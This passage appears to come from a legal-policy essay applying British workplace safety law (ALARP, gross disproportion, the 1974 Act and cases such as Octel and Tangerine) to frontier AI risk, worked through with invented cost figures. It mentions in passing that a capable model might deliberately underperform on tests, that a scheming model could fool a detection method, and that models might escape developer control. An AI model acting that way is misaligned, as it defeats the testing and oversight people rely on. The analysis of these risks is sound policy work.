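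If the developer applied that assumption to the £200 million example, the chance would become 1 and the benefit £1 trillion. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to pay up to £10 trillion for the safeguard. This is nearly as useless as assuming infinite severity, and HSE can hardly have meant it.

HSE's treatment of workplace chemicals in 2001 suggests a better reading. For some substances that might cause cancer or asthma, scientists could not identify a safe level of exposure. The suspicion of cancer put a chemical under a strict regime, but advisers still based the recommended maximum level on what good working practice could achieve, and they took social and economic factors into account. An AI regulator could likewise assume that somebody will try to make a virus with any model capable of helping. It could then require the strongest safeguards that are reasonably practicable,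 without multiplying the harm from a pandemic by a probability of 1.

The precautionary principle does not specify how much to spend. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the evidence behind new British regulations, says the principle allows ministers to decide despite scientific uncertainty, but the committee still expects the department concerned to show that its reasons for intervening are robust and proportionate. HSE asks for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations, but does not say how much stricter. It also wants regulators to consider a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risk.

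### Whether a larger factor can stand in for uncertainty

One way to quantify this caution would be to raise the disproportion factor whenever the estimates are poor. HSE already defends high factors partly as compensation for errors. Economists have reason to object, because the factor changes the purpose of the calculation. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve the conflict between gross disproportion and conventional cost-benefit analysis.

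An economist can argue that the estimate of the risk should account for uncertainty by averaging. Suppose half of the experts put the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in a million and the other half at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, which makes the safeguard worth £5 billion. It costs £200 million, so the developer must buy it even without a disproportion factor. If the regulator gave the pessimists a weight of only 2 per cent, the safeguard would still be worth slightly more than it costs. High estimates dominate the average because, at equal weight, a 1 in 100 chance adds ten thousand times as much to it as a 1 in a million chance.

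A defender of the factor can reply that companies don't average in this way. They usually enter a single best estimate, such as 1 in a million, and leave out the possibility that it is badly wrong. A factor of 10 then gives at least some protection, but it is crude. Protecting the public against a developer whose estimate is 10,000 times too low would require a factor of 10,000, and applying that factor to ordinary hazards, such as office stairs, would bankrupt the company.

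HSE's factors are also hard to apply when the probability is unknown, because they rise with the risk and the duty-holder has to know roughly how large the risk is before choosing one. A developer that believes the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million will use a smaller factor than one that believes it is 1 in 1,000. The factors therefore widen the disagreement between the two developers, although they were meant to protect the public if either was wrong.

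*Contributions to risk management*, a study from the University of Stavanger, criticises the way analysts use ALARP under uncertainty. They tend to examine each safety measure in isolation, although a measure may not work as intended and may have side effects that offset its benefit. They may also give caution the wrong weight for the decision. For example, an AI developer might install a filter and, feeling safer, open the model to ten times as many users. A high disproportion factor would have pushed the developer to buy the filter without anyone considering this effect.

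Averaging seems the better way to handle an uncertain probability, provided that someone other than the developer helps choose the estimates and their weights. The gross disproportion factor is still useful against developers who skew their estimates by a few per cent, or by half.

Averaging also has a weakness, because anyone can raise the result by asserting a high enough probability. HSE's demand for good reason to believe in the harm also helps here. A regulator could disregard any estimate, high or low, that came without an explanation of how the catastrophe would or would not happen.

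### Putting numbers on AI risk

Researchers have begun to build quantitative accounts of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes three main efforts from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues study cyber attacks from the attacker's side. They choose representative attacks, identify the expensive or difficult steps, and estimate how much AI reduces the cost of each step. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt techniques from nuclear power and aerospace, tracing paths forwards from what a model can do and backwards from the harm until the paths meet. They also try to allow for harms that spread or build up through society.

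Murray and colleagues developed the method behind the nine cyber models mentioned earlier. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it, an analyst picks a scenario, breaks it into a sequence of events and estimates each event as it would be without AI. The analyst then uses test scores and other indicators to estimate how far AI changes each event, and combines the results statistically into an overall risk estimate.

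In a simple version with invented figures, a hundred criminal groups each launch ten ransomware attacks a year on small firms. Of these attacks, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim £200,000, so the yearly loss is £10 million. AI lets the groups write malware and convincing emails faster, so each launches twenty attacks a year, of which 8 per cent succeed. AI therefore raises the yearly loss by £22 million, to £32 million.

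An investigator could check each of those figures against police records or insurance claims. An analyst estimating the risk of a pandemic started with a chatbot's help has few such records, and has to ask experts how many people would try, how many would obtain the materials, how much the model would help, and so on. If there are five such steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. In the £200 million example, a cost estimated at 20 times the benefit could actually be less than a tenth of the benefit.

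The review found little research that measures or estimates frontier AI risk, and some of the work that does report scores hardly explains where they came from. Loss of control is especially hard to estimate because there is no historical data to draw on. The review also notes that how and when to use expert judgement of frontier AI risk remains underexplored. These methods therefore cannot yet supply a range of estimates for catastrophe that a court or regulator could simply adopt.

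The methods are still useful for catastrophic risks because they show which guess matters most. If the answer barely changes with the number of would-be attackers but changes greatly with how much the model helps each one, the developer knows to spend its research budget on measuring that help. According to the review, the danger is that a single score hides the uncertainty and looks more precise than it is. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries will work for systems as complex and unpredictable as frontier models. They accept qualitative reasoning, which most existing AI safety cases contain.

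### Whether leaving out the numbers is overconfident

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish probability estimates, even if they are guesses, and update them later. They examined five companies' safety frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities. They argue that a developer that goes ahead must believe the risk is low enough, so it should state its estimate and let others criticise it. They cite NASA as an organisation that often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

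They don't think a developer can get a sound estimate of risk by adding up the dangers it has listed. It also has to estimate the chance that it failed to foresee a dangerous capability, that its tests missed one, and that its safeguards won't work. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines you have found is only part of the problem. The frameworks were strongest on the dangers that companies already understood and covered little of the rest.

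Collman and colleagues take their clearest example from Anthropic's framework of March 2025. The company recognised that a highly persuasive model could be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. In the same framework, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no danger outside its tests posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood danger is an obvious candidate for such a risk. They would accept an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage, but not an argument that it was too poorly understood to include.

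A very low risk estimate can be far too low if there is even a small chance that the analysis behind it is wrong. Suppose a developer concludes that a release has a 1 in a million chance of causing the catastrophe. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is mistaken, and the true chance would then be 1 in 100, the overall figure is about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the developer's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the developer missed something. A developer must therefore be extremely sure of its methods to claim 1 in a million honestly. Tests can't easily provide that assurance because, as Collman and colleagues point out, a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a capable model might deliberately underperform.

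Collman and colleagues' broader claim, that frameworks without probabilities imply too much confidence, is less convincing. A company that adds safeguards as soon as a model could help make a weapon, without estimating how many people would try, is doing roughly what HSE recommends when the likelihood is unknown. Overconfidence comes more from leaving dangers out of a framework and from treating a passed test as proof that the model is safe. Several of the frameworks have also changed since Collman and colleagues wrote. They also bring a strong view of their own, that disaster would be the most likely outcome if anyone built superintelligent AI with today's understanding.

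Publishing guesses also has a drawback. Collman and colleagues believe that competition pushes companies to play down their risks, and the same pressure would lower the numbers they publish. But an inspector can question a low number only if it is published. A developer under the British duty would need such a figure or argument anyway to justify the safeguards it rejected.

### Deciding without an agreed probability

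Many safety decisions can be made without a probability. In 1993 HSE studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, a street fair in a London suburb that drew about 50,000 people a year. HSE's staff watched the fair being set up, run and dismantled, and found that crews were taking down rides while crowds were still there. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", without needing to estimate the yearly chance of a crush, and compared the fair with published guidance and similar events. The organisers and emergency services adopted a series of changes, and a year later HSE found significant improvements.

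HSE gives a more serious example when explaining why it would not have licensed the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Under certain conditions, when the cooling water in that reactor turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up and boil more water. An inspector could reject the design for that reason without estimating how often an operator would let it happen. An AI regulator might likewise refuse to let a developer give an untested model unrestricted internet access.

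Engineers have simple tools for less obvious cases. One is a chart by Skelton (2019), from slides published by the consultancy Risktec, that grades a measure's benefit and effort as low, medium or high. If the benefit is medium, the company should go ahead when the effort is low, but when the effort is high it should consider the measure only if the risk is high. The grades still depend on a judgement about likelihood, but people who disagree about the exact probability may well agree on the grade.

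The probability of a danger often cancels out when we compare safeguards against it. Suppose one filter costs £2 million and removes 40 per cent of the risk of a pandemic, while another costs £200 million and removes 50 per cent. The cheaper filter removes 80 times as much risk per pound, whether the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, so the developer should install it first. This comparison doesn't settle whether the developer must also buy the expensive one, and British law doesn't excuse leaving out a measure merely because another is better value.

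Some safeguards are also so cheap that everyone with a serious opinion would require them. The table uses the earlier hypothetical release that might kill a million people, and assumes each safeguard would halve the chance of those deaths.

| Cost of the safeguard | Required with a factor of 1 if the chance is at least | Required with a factor of 10 if the chance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 million |
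| £2 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| £200 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| £20 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |

If experts' estimates of the probability of a £1 trillion harm run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and the disproportion factor is 10, every estimate would require a safeguard that costs less than £10 million. None would require one that costs more than £100 billion. In either case, the experts don't need to agree on the probability. Many useful measures probably cost less than £10 million, such as keeping tamper-proof records, limiting what a model can reach during tests, or running an existing filter.

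Better testing may also count as a reasonably practicable measure. HSE warns that inspecting a part more often does not make it less likely to fail unless someone repairs it, and testing a model likewise doesn't make it safer by itself. But a £5 million study that could distinguish a 1 in a million danger from a 1 in 100 danger would be well worth the money for a developer deciding whether to spend £200 million. HSE also warns against "paralysis by analysis", which applies to a developer that keeps commissioning studies instead of deciding.

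If the safeguard cost between £10 million and £100 billion, the experts would still disagree about whether the law required it. The range is wide because their estimates are far apart, and it includes the measures that developers are most likely to resist, such as retraining a model from scratch or holding it back for a year. Ranking also fails when a developer must divide its money between two different dangers, because the developer then needs to know their relative likelihood. And the cheapness argument assumes that the safeguard works. If a scheming model can fool a £2 million method for detecting scheming, the method is worth nothing, however high the chance of catastrophe.

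Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, once the prosecution had proved a material risk, a developer that could not prove gross disproportion would lose these disputed cases. That would favour caution, but developers would not know whether they had done enough until a jury decided. A regulator could instead take evidence from experts who disagree, publish the probabilities that developers must use for models with particular capabilities, and revise them as the evidence changed. The government already tells analysts what value to put on preventing a death, which is no easier to discover by experiment. The published probabilities would often be wrong, but every developer would use the same ones, so none could justify omitting a safeguard by choosing its own.

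## Whether benefits lost by delaying or withholding a model count as costs

In the invented example, the only cost of the £200 million safeguard was its price. Most safeguards also take time. If this one takes three months to build and test, the developer loses three months of sales and everyone who would have used the model has to wait. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer loses £3 billion of income, after subtracting what it saves by not running the model, and that the public loses £30 billion of medical, economic and safety benefits beyond what customers would have paid.

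Whether the law requires the safeguard depends on which of these losses count as part of the sacrifice. The table uses a disproportion factor of 10 and the same safeguard as before, which halves the chance of a million deaths.

| Losses counted | Total sacrifice | Lowest chance of the deaths at which the law requires the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the safeguard | £200 million | 1 in 50,000 |
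| Price and the developer's lost income | £3.2 billion | 1 in 3,100 |
| Price, lost income and lost public benefit | £33.2 billion | 1 in 300 |
| All three, if the £33 billion arrives three months late | About £480 million | 1 in 21,000 |

The threshold changes by a factor of 166 between the first row and the third, whereas removing the word "gross" from the test would change it by a factor of ten at most.

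### What a developer may count

HSE lets a duty-holder count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training people to use it. The duty-holder may also count the business it loses if it shuts a plant solely to fit the measure, and any lasting loss of output afterwards. ORR, the rail regulator, likewise counts lost productivity. If a filter slows a model down or refuses harmless questions by mistake, the sales the developer loses as a result are part of the sacrifice.

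Only losses caused by the safety measure itself count as costs. If the developer also spends the three months improving the model's coding, it cannot count that work as a cost of the safeguard. HSE also expects duty-holders to minimise shutdown losses, for example by fitting a new control during planned maintenance. An AI developer could build its filter while the model was still training or being examined by outside testers. If that cut the delay from three months to two weeks, the lost income would fall to about £460 million and the threshold would move from 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 15,000.

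An unreleased model has no output to lose yet, so the cost of delaying it depends on the release date from which the delay is measured. For an unbuilt plant, HSE starts from a design already known to be reasonably practicable. The equivalent for a model would be a release date that leaves time for all the testing good practice requires. Suppose a model would earn £1 billion a month. The developer announces a release for June, although proper testing would take until August, and a safeguard then delays the release until September. Only the month after August is a cost of the safeguard, so the lost income is £1 billion instead of £3 billion.

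Any savings from a safeguard reduce its cost. If the £200 million filter also stops enough fraud to save the developer £50 million, its net cost is £150 million. But when HSE assesses possible regulations, it does not subtract savings that depend on the state of the market, gains in commercial reputation or civil damages avoided. Those damages could be large for AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A safeguard that prevented such a lawsuit might pay for itself, but HSE's method would not count the damages avoided.

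### Income lost and income postponed

When an oil platform closes for repairs, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later. HSE therefore lets the company count only the interest on the delayed income and any extra operating costs, not the value of the oil. This rule applies where the life of the plant depends on how long it operates rather than on calendar time.

When an AI model becomes outdated depends mostly on the date, not on how long it has been on sale. If a better model will replace it next June regardless, delaying its release by three months permanently loses three months of sales. But if the developer's next model is also delayed by three months, the first may sell for as long as it would have otherwise, and much of the income is only postponed.

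In the last row of the table, the whole £33 billion arrives three months late. At HSE's minimum discount rate for costs, 3.5 per cent a year, that delay costs about £280 million. This is the most favourable assumption for the safeguard, because the income may be delayed much longer. An oil platform recovers the oil it missed at the end of the field's life, which may be many years away. Likewise, if the model sells steadily for two years after its release, a three-month delay means the developer receives three months of income two years late. Waiting two years for £33 billion costs about £2.2 billion, which changes the threshold to 1 in 4,200.

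Some public benefits are permanently lost if a model is delayed. If the model would help doctors find cancers earlier, a patient who dies during the delay gains nothing from its later release. A developer that wants to count public benefits would have to separate these from benefits that can wait, such as cheaper software.

### Whose losses belong on the scale

On the narrow reading of "sacrifice", only the developer's own money, time and trouble count. HSE explicitly adopts this reading. Under its checklist, the duty-holder must have incurred all the costs it claims, and costs to other parties, such as members of the public, should not count. So the £3 billion can be counted, at least in part, but the £30 billion cannot.

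But HSE's guidance does not bind the courts, and a developer could argue for a wider reading. In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith spoke of the sacrifice involved in a measure without saying whose. In *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia* (2011), as Radov and colleagues report, the Court of Appeal said that reasonable practicability depends on all the circumstances, including "the implications of suggested methods" of avoiding the risk. The developer could call a delay to medical research one of those implications. That would stretch the court's words, since the implications of a safety measure are usually its effects on the business that has to take it.

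Benefits to the public matter in the British system mainly in deciding whether society should tolerate a risk at all. When HSE decides how to regulate an industry, it also considers more than a duty-holder has to. In HSE's example, a railway raises its fares, and some passengers may switch to cars, which are more dangerous. The railway need not take this into account, because it controls only one of the many things that affect how people travel and cannot estimate the overall effect. HSE thinks the government could properly consider it.

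The best argument for the narrow reading is that the developer would otherwise estimate the public's losses itself. An inspector can check the price of a filter against invoices and the lost income against sales records, but there are no records for checking an estimate of the scientific discoveries a model might have made. The developer also profits from an early release, so it has an incentive to produce a high figure. And if ministers have already taken the benefits of AI into account when setting a tolerability limit, those benefits are counted twice when a developer cites them to refuse a safeguard.

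Ordinary economics supports the wide reading. In a discussion of nuclear regulation, Radov and colleagues write that economic impact is a matter of social costs and benefits, and that resources should go where they produce the most benefit. Their argument applies to other fields too. HSE's comparison already includes people outside the company whom a safeguard would protect, so leaving out those it would harm looks inconsistent.

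The inconsistency matters most when lives are at stake whether or not the safeguard is adopted. If the chance of the million deaths is 1 in 2,000, the safeguard saves 250 lives on average. The narrow reading requires it, even counting the £3 billion of lost income. But suppose the model would have prevented 2,000 deaths from missed cancers during the three months of delay. The narrow reading would then require a measure that leads to eight times as many deaths as it prevents.

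HSE says a duty-holder should give up a measure that is more dangerous than the problem it solves, but this rule covers only risks that the measure creates or moves. It does not cover the benefits lost when a safeguard delays a model that could help with cancer, because cancer is an existing danger that neither the safeguard nor the developer created.

The narrow reading still seems better for most safeguards, because an inspector can check the figures and most safeguards do not delay a life-saving product. For the rare safeguard that does, a minister or regulator could weigh the public's losses using evidence from people other than the developer, and could give hospitals early access to the model. Fingleton's proposed test would change this, because it requires courts to consider whether a measure might prevent a "desirable activity". If an AI bill copied that wording, developers would argue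 that a useful model was a desirable activity, and courts would have to hear evidence about the £30 billion.

### Speculative benefits and speculative harms

Anyone who counts public benefits has to deal with claims as uncertain as those about catastrophe. A developer could claim a 1 in 100 chance that its model will lead to a treatment that saves a million lives. At £2 million a life, this is worth £20 billion on average. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard is worth £1 billion and the developer need spend no more than £10 billion on it, so the possible treatment alone would excuse the developer from adopting the safeguard. Somebody else could then claim a larger harm and the developer a larger benefit, even that humanity's whole future is at stake or that AI would secure it, without anyone having measured anything.

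A three-month delay postpones the treatment, so much of the problem disappears when only the losses from the delay are counted. If the treatment would save its million lives evenly over ten years, starting three months late would lose 25,000 of them, valued at £50 billion. At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss is £500 million, a fortieth of the developer's figure. With the price of the safeguard added, the threshold would be about 1 in 14,000.

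The developer should also have to explain how the model would lead to the treatment. A regulator could require as good a reason to believe in the benefit as HSE requires to believe in a harm before taking precautions against it. A general expectation that AI will transform medicine would carry very little weight compared with a trial in which an earlier model found promising drugs. HSE already asks duty-holders to justify their cost figures and to test whether changing the uncertain ones changes the answer.

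A consistent calculation would also include the benefits that a catastrophe would destroy. Radov and colleagues note that the usual figures for a nuclear accident leave out its effects on the rest of the industry and on future energy policy. If a pandemic started with an AI model's help led governments to stop AI development for two years, the public would lose much more than from a three-month delay to one model. For instance, if ten developers each provided £30 billion of public benefit every three months, a two-year stop would cost the public £2.4 trillion, more than the £2 trillion value placed on the deaths. Including this loss would lower the threshold on the wide reading from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 660.

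### Benefits inside the risk calculation

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* offers a way to count benefits and harms together when an engineering company is deciding whether to use an AI model. Three of the five researchers who wrote it list HSE among their affiliations. They define model risk as the expected impact of using a model:

**model risk = the sum, over every situation and every output, of (chance of the situation × chance of that output in it × impact of the result)**

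Harms count as positive numbers and benefits as negative ones, so a useful model can have a lower risk than a harmless but useless one. The company then chooses the option with the lowest total. Existing practice is one of the options, because human inspectors also make mistakes.

In the case study, inspectors check X-ray images of welds for defects. The researchers trained an image classifier and tested it on 246 images. It classified 231 correctly, but passed nine damaged welds as sound. The researchers compared three ways of working. In the first, an inspector checks every image for £350 and is assumed to make no mistakes. In the second, the company relies entirely on the model. In the third, a hybrid, an inspector checks only the images in which the model detects cracking or lack of penetration (where the weld does not go deep enough), the two most serious defects. The totals include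 inspections, repairs and the expected cost of failures.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for damaged ones. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5 per cent of the welds are sound.

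The paper also calculates what further testing of the model would be worth. Testing has value only if the results might change the company's choice. It had no value for sound welds, where better information was not expected to change the best option, and the most value for lack of penetration, where the options cost nearly the same. For 100 images from a project with that defect, perfect information about the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. The paper treats the model risk as ALARP at the point where more testing would cost more than it was worth.

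This is a plain balance of cost and benefit, with no disproportion factor. In the weld example, a pound saved on inspections cancels a pound of expected damage from a ruptured pressure vessel. Under *Edwards*, the company would have to give the damage more weight. A rough test is to treat all of the extra cost of a damaged weld under the hybrid, about £1,670 on average, as harm and multiply it by ten. The hybrid would then be the better choice only if about 98 per cent of the welds were sound.

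The dispute about whose benefits count also does not arise in the paper's case study, because the company that saves the inspection fees also owes the duty, and HSE already lets it set savings against costs. Applying the same formula to a frontier model would mean entering the £30 billion as a negative harm, which assumes the wide reading is correct. It would also let a developer offset a risk to one group with benefits to another.

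### When the test requires a company to use AI

The same test can make it unlawful for an employer not to use AI. Blycha and colleagues argue that when a tool outperforms a person and is cost-efficient, a duty to do what is reasonably practicable "converts the option of using it into an obligation". They rely on Australian safety law, which also uses gross disproportion.

The same reasoning applies to the British duty. Suppose a warehouse has a 1 in 50 chance each year that a forklift will kill a worker, and a camera system that recognises people would remove that risk. At £2 million a life, the system is worth £40,000 a year. With HSE's factor of up to 3 for workers, the employer might have to pay up to £120,000 a year for it. If drivers became careless because they trusted the cameras, the employer would subtract the added risk from the benefit.

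Some of Blycha and colleagues' examples support their argument less strongly. Australia has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars and other light vehicles since March 2025, and aviation rules require pilots to follow a collision-avoidance system when it contradicts air traffic control. Regulators wrote a specific rule in both cases, so the examples show that law can require people to use automation, but not that a general duty would have done so by itself. A court would also need good evidence that the tool worked in the employer's own conditions.

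Their argument answers part of the case for the wide reading. The existing test counts the safety benefits of AI when an employer decides whether to use a model, but not when a developer decides whether to release one. The warehouse can't be at fault for failing to install cameras that nobody sells, and its duty to use them doesn't oblige anyone to make or sell them. Blycha and colleagues also point out that the duty stays with a person even when the law expects that person to rely on a machine. An employer that had to install the cameras would remain responsible for the forklift trucks.

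### If a rival will release anyway

A developer may argue that delaying its model would achieve nothing because a competitor will release a similar one without the safeguard. The framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026 had a clause reflecting this argument.

Whether the argument works depends on how the harm would happen. If each model might escape its developer's control, the two risks add together. With a 1 in 1,000 chance for each model, halving the chance for one removes the same amount of risk whether or not the other exists, so the safeguard is still worth £1 billion.

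The argument is stronger when the danger is misuse, because an attacker refused by one model can try the other. If every attacker did that, the safeguard would prevent nothing. If four in five did, it would still be worth £200 million, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £2 billion on it. The developer would have to buy the safeguard if its price were the only cost, but could refuse if it would also lose £3 billion of income. The developer therefore needs evidence of how many attackers would switch, not just evidence that a rival exists.

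HSE's railway example suggests that a developer may not be able to use the argument. HSE says an employer need only consider risks that are present in its own business and that it can eliminate or control. A developer controls what its own model does, but it does not control a rival's release, just as the railway does not control who buys a car. An inspector could therefore tell the developer to deal with its own risk and leave the combined effect to the government. The government could then impose the same safeguard on every developer that sells in Britain, although it could not easily stop a release abroad.

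The argument also undermines any claim for lost public benefits. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, patients and businesses can use that one, and the public loses much less than £30 billion. The developer cannot tell a court both that its restraint is pointless because people will get the same abilities elsewhere and that restraint would deprive them of those abilities. On the economists' view, even the £3 billion is not a loss to society if customers pay it to the rival, but it still counts on the narrow reading because the developer loses it.

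### Holding back part or all of a model

A developer that needs three months to finish a safeguard could, in the meantime, sell the model only to hospitals, banks and other customers whose identity and purpose it had checked. Suppose those customers account for 60 per cent of the income and 70 per cent of the public benefit, and add hardly any risk. Compared with withholding the model from everyone, the developer then loses £1.2 billion of income instead of £3 billion, and the public loses £9 billion of benefit instead of £30 billion. The threshold becomes about 1 in 7,100 on the narrow reading and 1 in 960 on the wide one.

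HSE expects duty-holders to reduce shutdown costs where they can, so a developer that could have sold to vetted customers should not be able to count the whole £3 billion as a cost. The option of a restricted release therefore makes it harder to justify refusing the safeguard.

OpenAI went further when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The loss from such a decision depends on what people can use in the meantime. They can usually keep using an older model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If older models already provided 90 per cent of the invented £30 billion, the public would lose £3 billion, and the threshold on the wide reading would be 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 300. The developer can reduce its loss too, because some of the work on an unreleased model will go into its successor.

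A regulator would find it harder to require a developer to withhold a model permanently. HSE says that, depending on the legal context, it could not reject a design if doing so would prevent the business from achieving its "very essence", and could only ask how to make that design as safe as reasonably practicable. A developer would say that releasing its most capable model was the essence of its business. The regulator could reply that the business is to provide AI services, which the developer can do with an older or restricted model. HSE expects real conflicts of this kind to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways.

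If the danger came from the same ability that customers wanted, such as designing new viruses for vaccine research, there might be no safer version worth selling. The reasonably practicable test would then give the regulator a weak basis for keeping the model off the market. A tolerability limit would give it a stronger basis, because ministers could consider the loss of vaccines when they set the limit.

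## Harms that pass through misusers and downstream deployers

A model that can design new viruses causes harm only if someone uses it to make and release one, and the developer will probably never have heard of that person. The operator of a nuclear plant owns the reactor, trains the people who run it and can shut it down. An AI developer controls how it trains its model, but the harm may also depend on a criminal user, a careless deployer, or someone who downloads the model and retrains it. The developer can then argue that it could not have stopped them.

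British law has dealt with partial control for decades, because factories and chemical works rely on contractors. A company that controls only part of a danger still owes a duty for the risk its own business creates. Its limited control affects which precautions are reasonably practicable for it.

### Risks from the conduct of a business

Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires an employer to conduct its "undertaking" (its business) so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, people outside its workforce are not exposed to risk. The leading case on the scope of this duty is *R v Associated Octel*, described in The Independent's *Law Report* (1996).

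In June 1990 Octel had shut its chemical plant at Ellesmere Port for annual maintenance, and a contracting firm was repairing the lining of a tank. One of its workers, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and set fire to the vapour, burning him badly. Octel argued that it could not be guilty because it had no right to control how independent contractors did their work.

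The House of Lords upheld the conviction. Lord Hoffmann said that section 3 places a duty on the employer itself, and that the question is whether the activity is part of the employer's undertaking. Running a chemical plant includes having its tanks repaired. An employer that hires a contractor for such work must insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions are needed to avoid the risk.

Octel required contractors to fill in a form before each job and get permission from its engineers, who were supposed to consider the precautions. But the prosecution showed that the engineers ran this system perfunctorily. Octel had given Mr Cuthbert protective clothing and a mask, but not a special lamp, a closed container for the acetone or forced ventilation.

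Two years earlier, in *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester*, a judge had taken the opposite view, holding that if a company leaves a contractor to work as it thinks fit, the work is "wholly the contractor's undertaking". Under that rule, a company could have reduced its liability by supervising less. The House of Lords doubted the *Jester* decision in *Octel*.

Control still affects how much a company has to do. *Judicial Interpretations of General Duties of Care* (Brooks, 1994) discusses a Scottish case in which workers crossed an unsafe barge to reach a construction site. Brooks argues that the main contractor had a duty whether or not it controlled the barge, but that the steps it had to take depended on its control.

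Training, testing and running a model are plainly part of a developer's undertaking, but it is less clear that a customer's use of the model is. Mr Cuthbert's firm was working for Octel, whereas a hospital that buys access to a model is running its own business. The developer could argue that its undertaking ends when it delivers the answer. A prosecutor would reply that the developer's computers produced the answer, and that section 3 protects anyone this might affect. *Octel* does not settle the point, but the prosecutor's argument seems stronger when the developer runs the model itself than when somebody else has downloaded it.

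### What other people can be expected to do

A prosecution may still fail if the defendant could not have foreseen how someone else would behave. In *Austin Rover*, a car maker had hired the contractor Westleyshire to clean the sumps under the paint-spraying booths at its Cowley works. Westleyshire told its workers to use only the thinners it supplied, to stay out of a sump while anyone was cleaning the booth above, and to use approved safety lamps.

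One weekend the workers broke all three rules. A man in the booth used thinners he found there, which drained into the sump where his colleague Eldridge was working with an unapproved lamp. A flash fire killed Eldridge. Westleyshire was convicted as his employer. Austin Rover was prosecuted under section 4, which covers people who control premises where others work. The House of Lords cleared the company because, as Brooks explains, the prosecution had not shown that it could have foreseen that the workers would ignore their instructions.

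Lord Jauncey, who gave the main judgment, compared the case to that of a warehouse owner who lets an upper floor to a tenant, who then secretly loads it to twice its safe weight. He thought prosecuting the owner would be against "common sense and justice". Brooks objects that people often ignore instructions, so disobedience can itself be foreseeable. An owner who knows that a tenant stores heavy machinery ought to consider whether the floor might be overloaded. Brooks also thinks a prosecution of Austin Rover under section 3 would have succeeded, because that section does not require the prosecutor to prove what the defendant could foresee.

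The Court of Appeal moved away from that reading of section 3 in the joined *Tangerine* and *Veolia* appeals of 2011. It held that foreseeability is relevant both to whether a material risk existed and to what was reasonably practicable, but it dismissed both companies' appeals. Tangerine's employee had died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine, and the company said it could not have foreseen that he would enter the machine without isolating it. In the other case, two men were picking litter for Veolia beside a dual carriageway, one on foot and the other driving a van slowly behind him. A lorry struck the van, which shot forward and killed the man on foot, an agency worker. *Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) reports Veolia's argument that the risk came from bad driving by a member of the public, which the company could not control.

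The court held that only the risk has to be foreseeable, not the way the accident happened. Veal, whose firm represented parties in the appeals, describes Veolia's risk in *Controlled risks* as that of a vehicle hitting someone who works beside a fast road. Veolia could control how and where its own people worked, though not the lorry. Lord Justice Hughes said that employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

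A developer cannot foresee which user will try to make a weapon, or by what trick, but it can foresee that somebody will try. Terms of use that forbid weapons research do not change this. ETUI-REHS, the European trade unions' research institute, criticises a British case in which an employer escaped conviction over an obvious electrocution hazard because the worker's training and the instructions at the base of a telescopic tower were enough to make the danger "unforeseeable". Even if that decision was right, it would help a developer very little, because a terrorist, unlike a trained electrician who wants to stay alive, has no reason to follow the rules he is given.

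### Whether a model is an "article for use at work"

The suppliers' duty in section 6 covers an "article for use at work". The law firm Pinsent Masons explains this as plant designed for use by people at work, or a component of such plant. Plant includes any machinery, equipment or appliance. HSE says the section applies only where no more specific product safety law does.

Software that steers a forklift truck could well be a component. A model that office workers use through a web browser is harder to classify. A prosecutor could call it equipment, and it would not matter that people also use it at home, because the Act covers things designed for use at work "whether exclusively or not". But "article" suggests a physical object, and the customer of a hosted model never receives one. In the barge case, the Scottish court said the Act creates crimes and so "must be strictly construed". A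 court that took the same approach would probably not extend "article" to a hosted model.

Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 would not cover most misuse. It requires the supplier to make the article safe when "a person at work" is using or maintaining it, which excludes someone planning an attack at home.

Section 6 is more useful as a pattern for a new law because it divides responsibility between suppliers and customers in some detail. As it now stands, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires a designer to do the research needed to discover risks and to eliminate or minimise them so far as is reasonably practicable. The supplier must test the article, tell customers how to use it safely, and send them new information if a serious risk comes to light. These duties cover only matters within the supplier's control.

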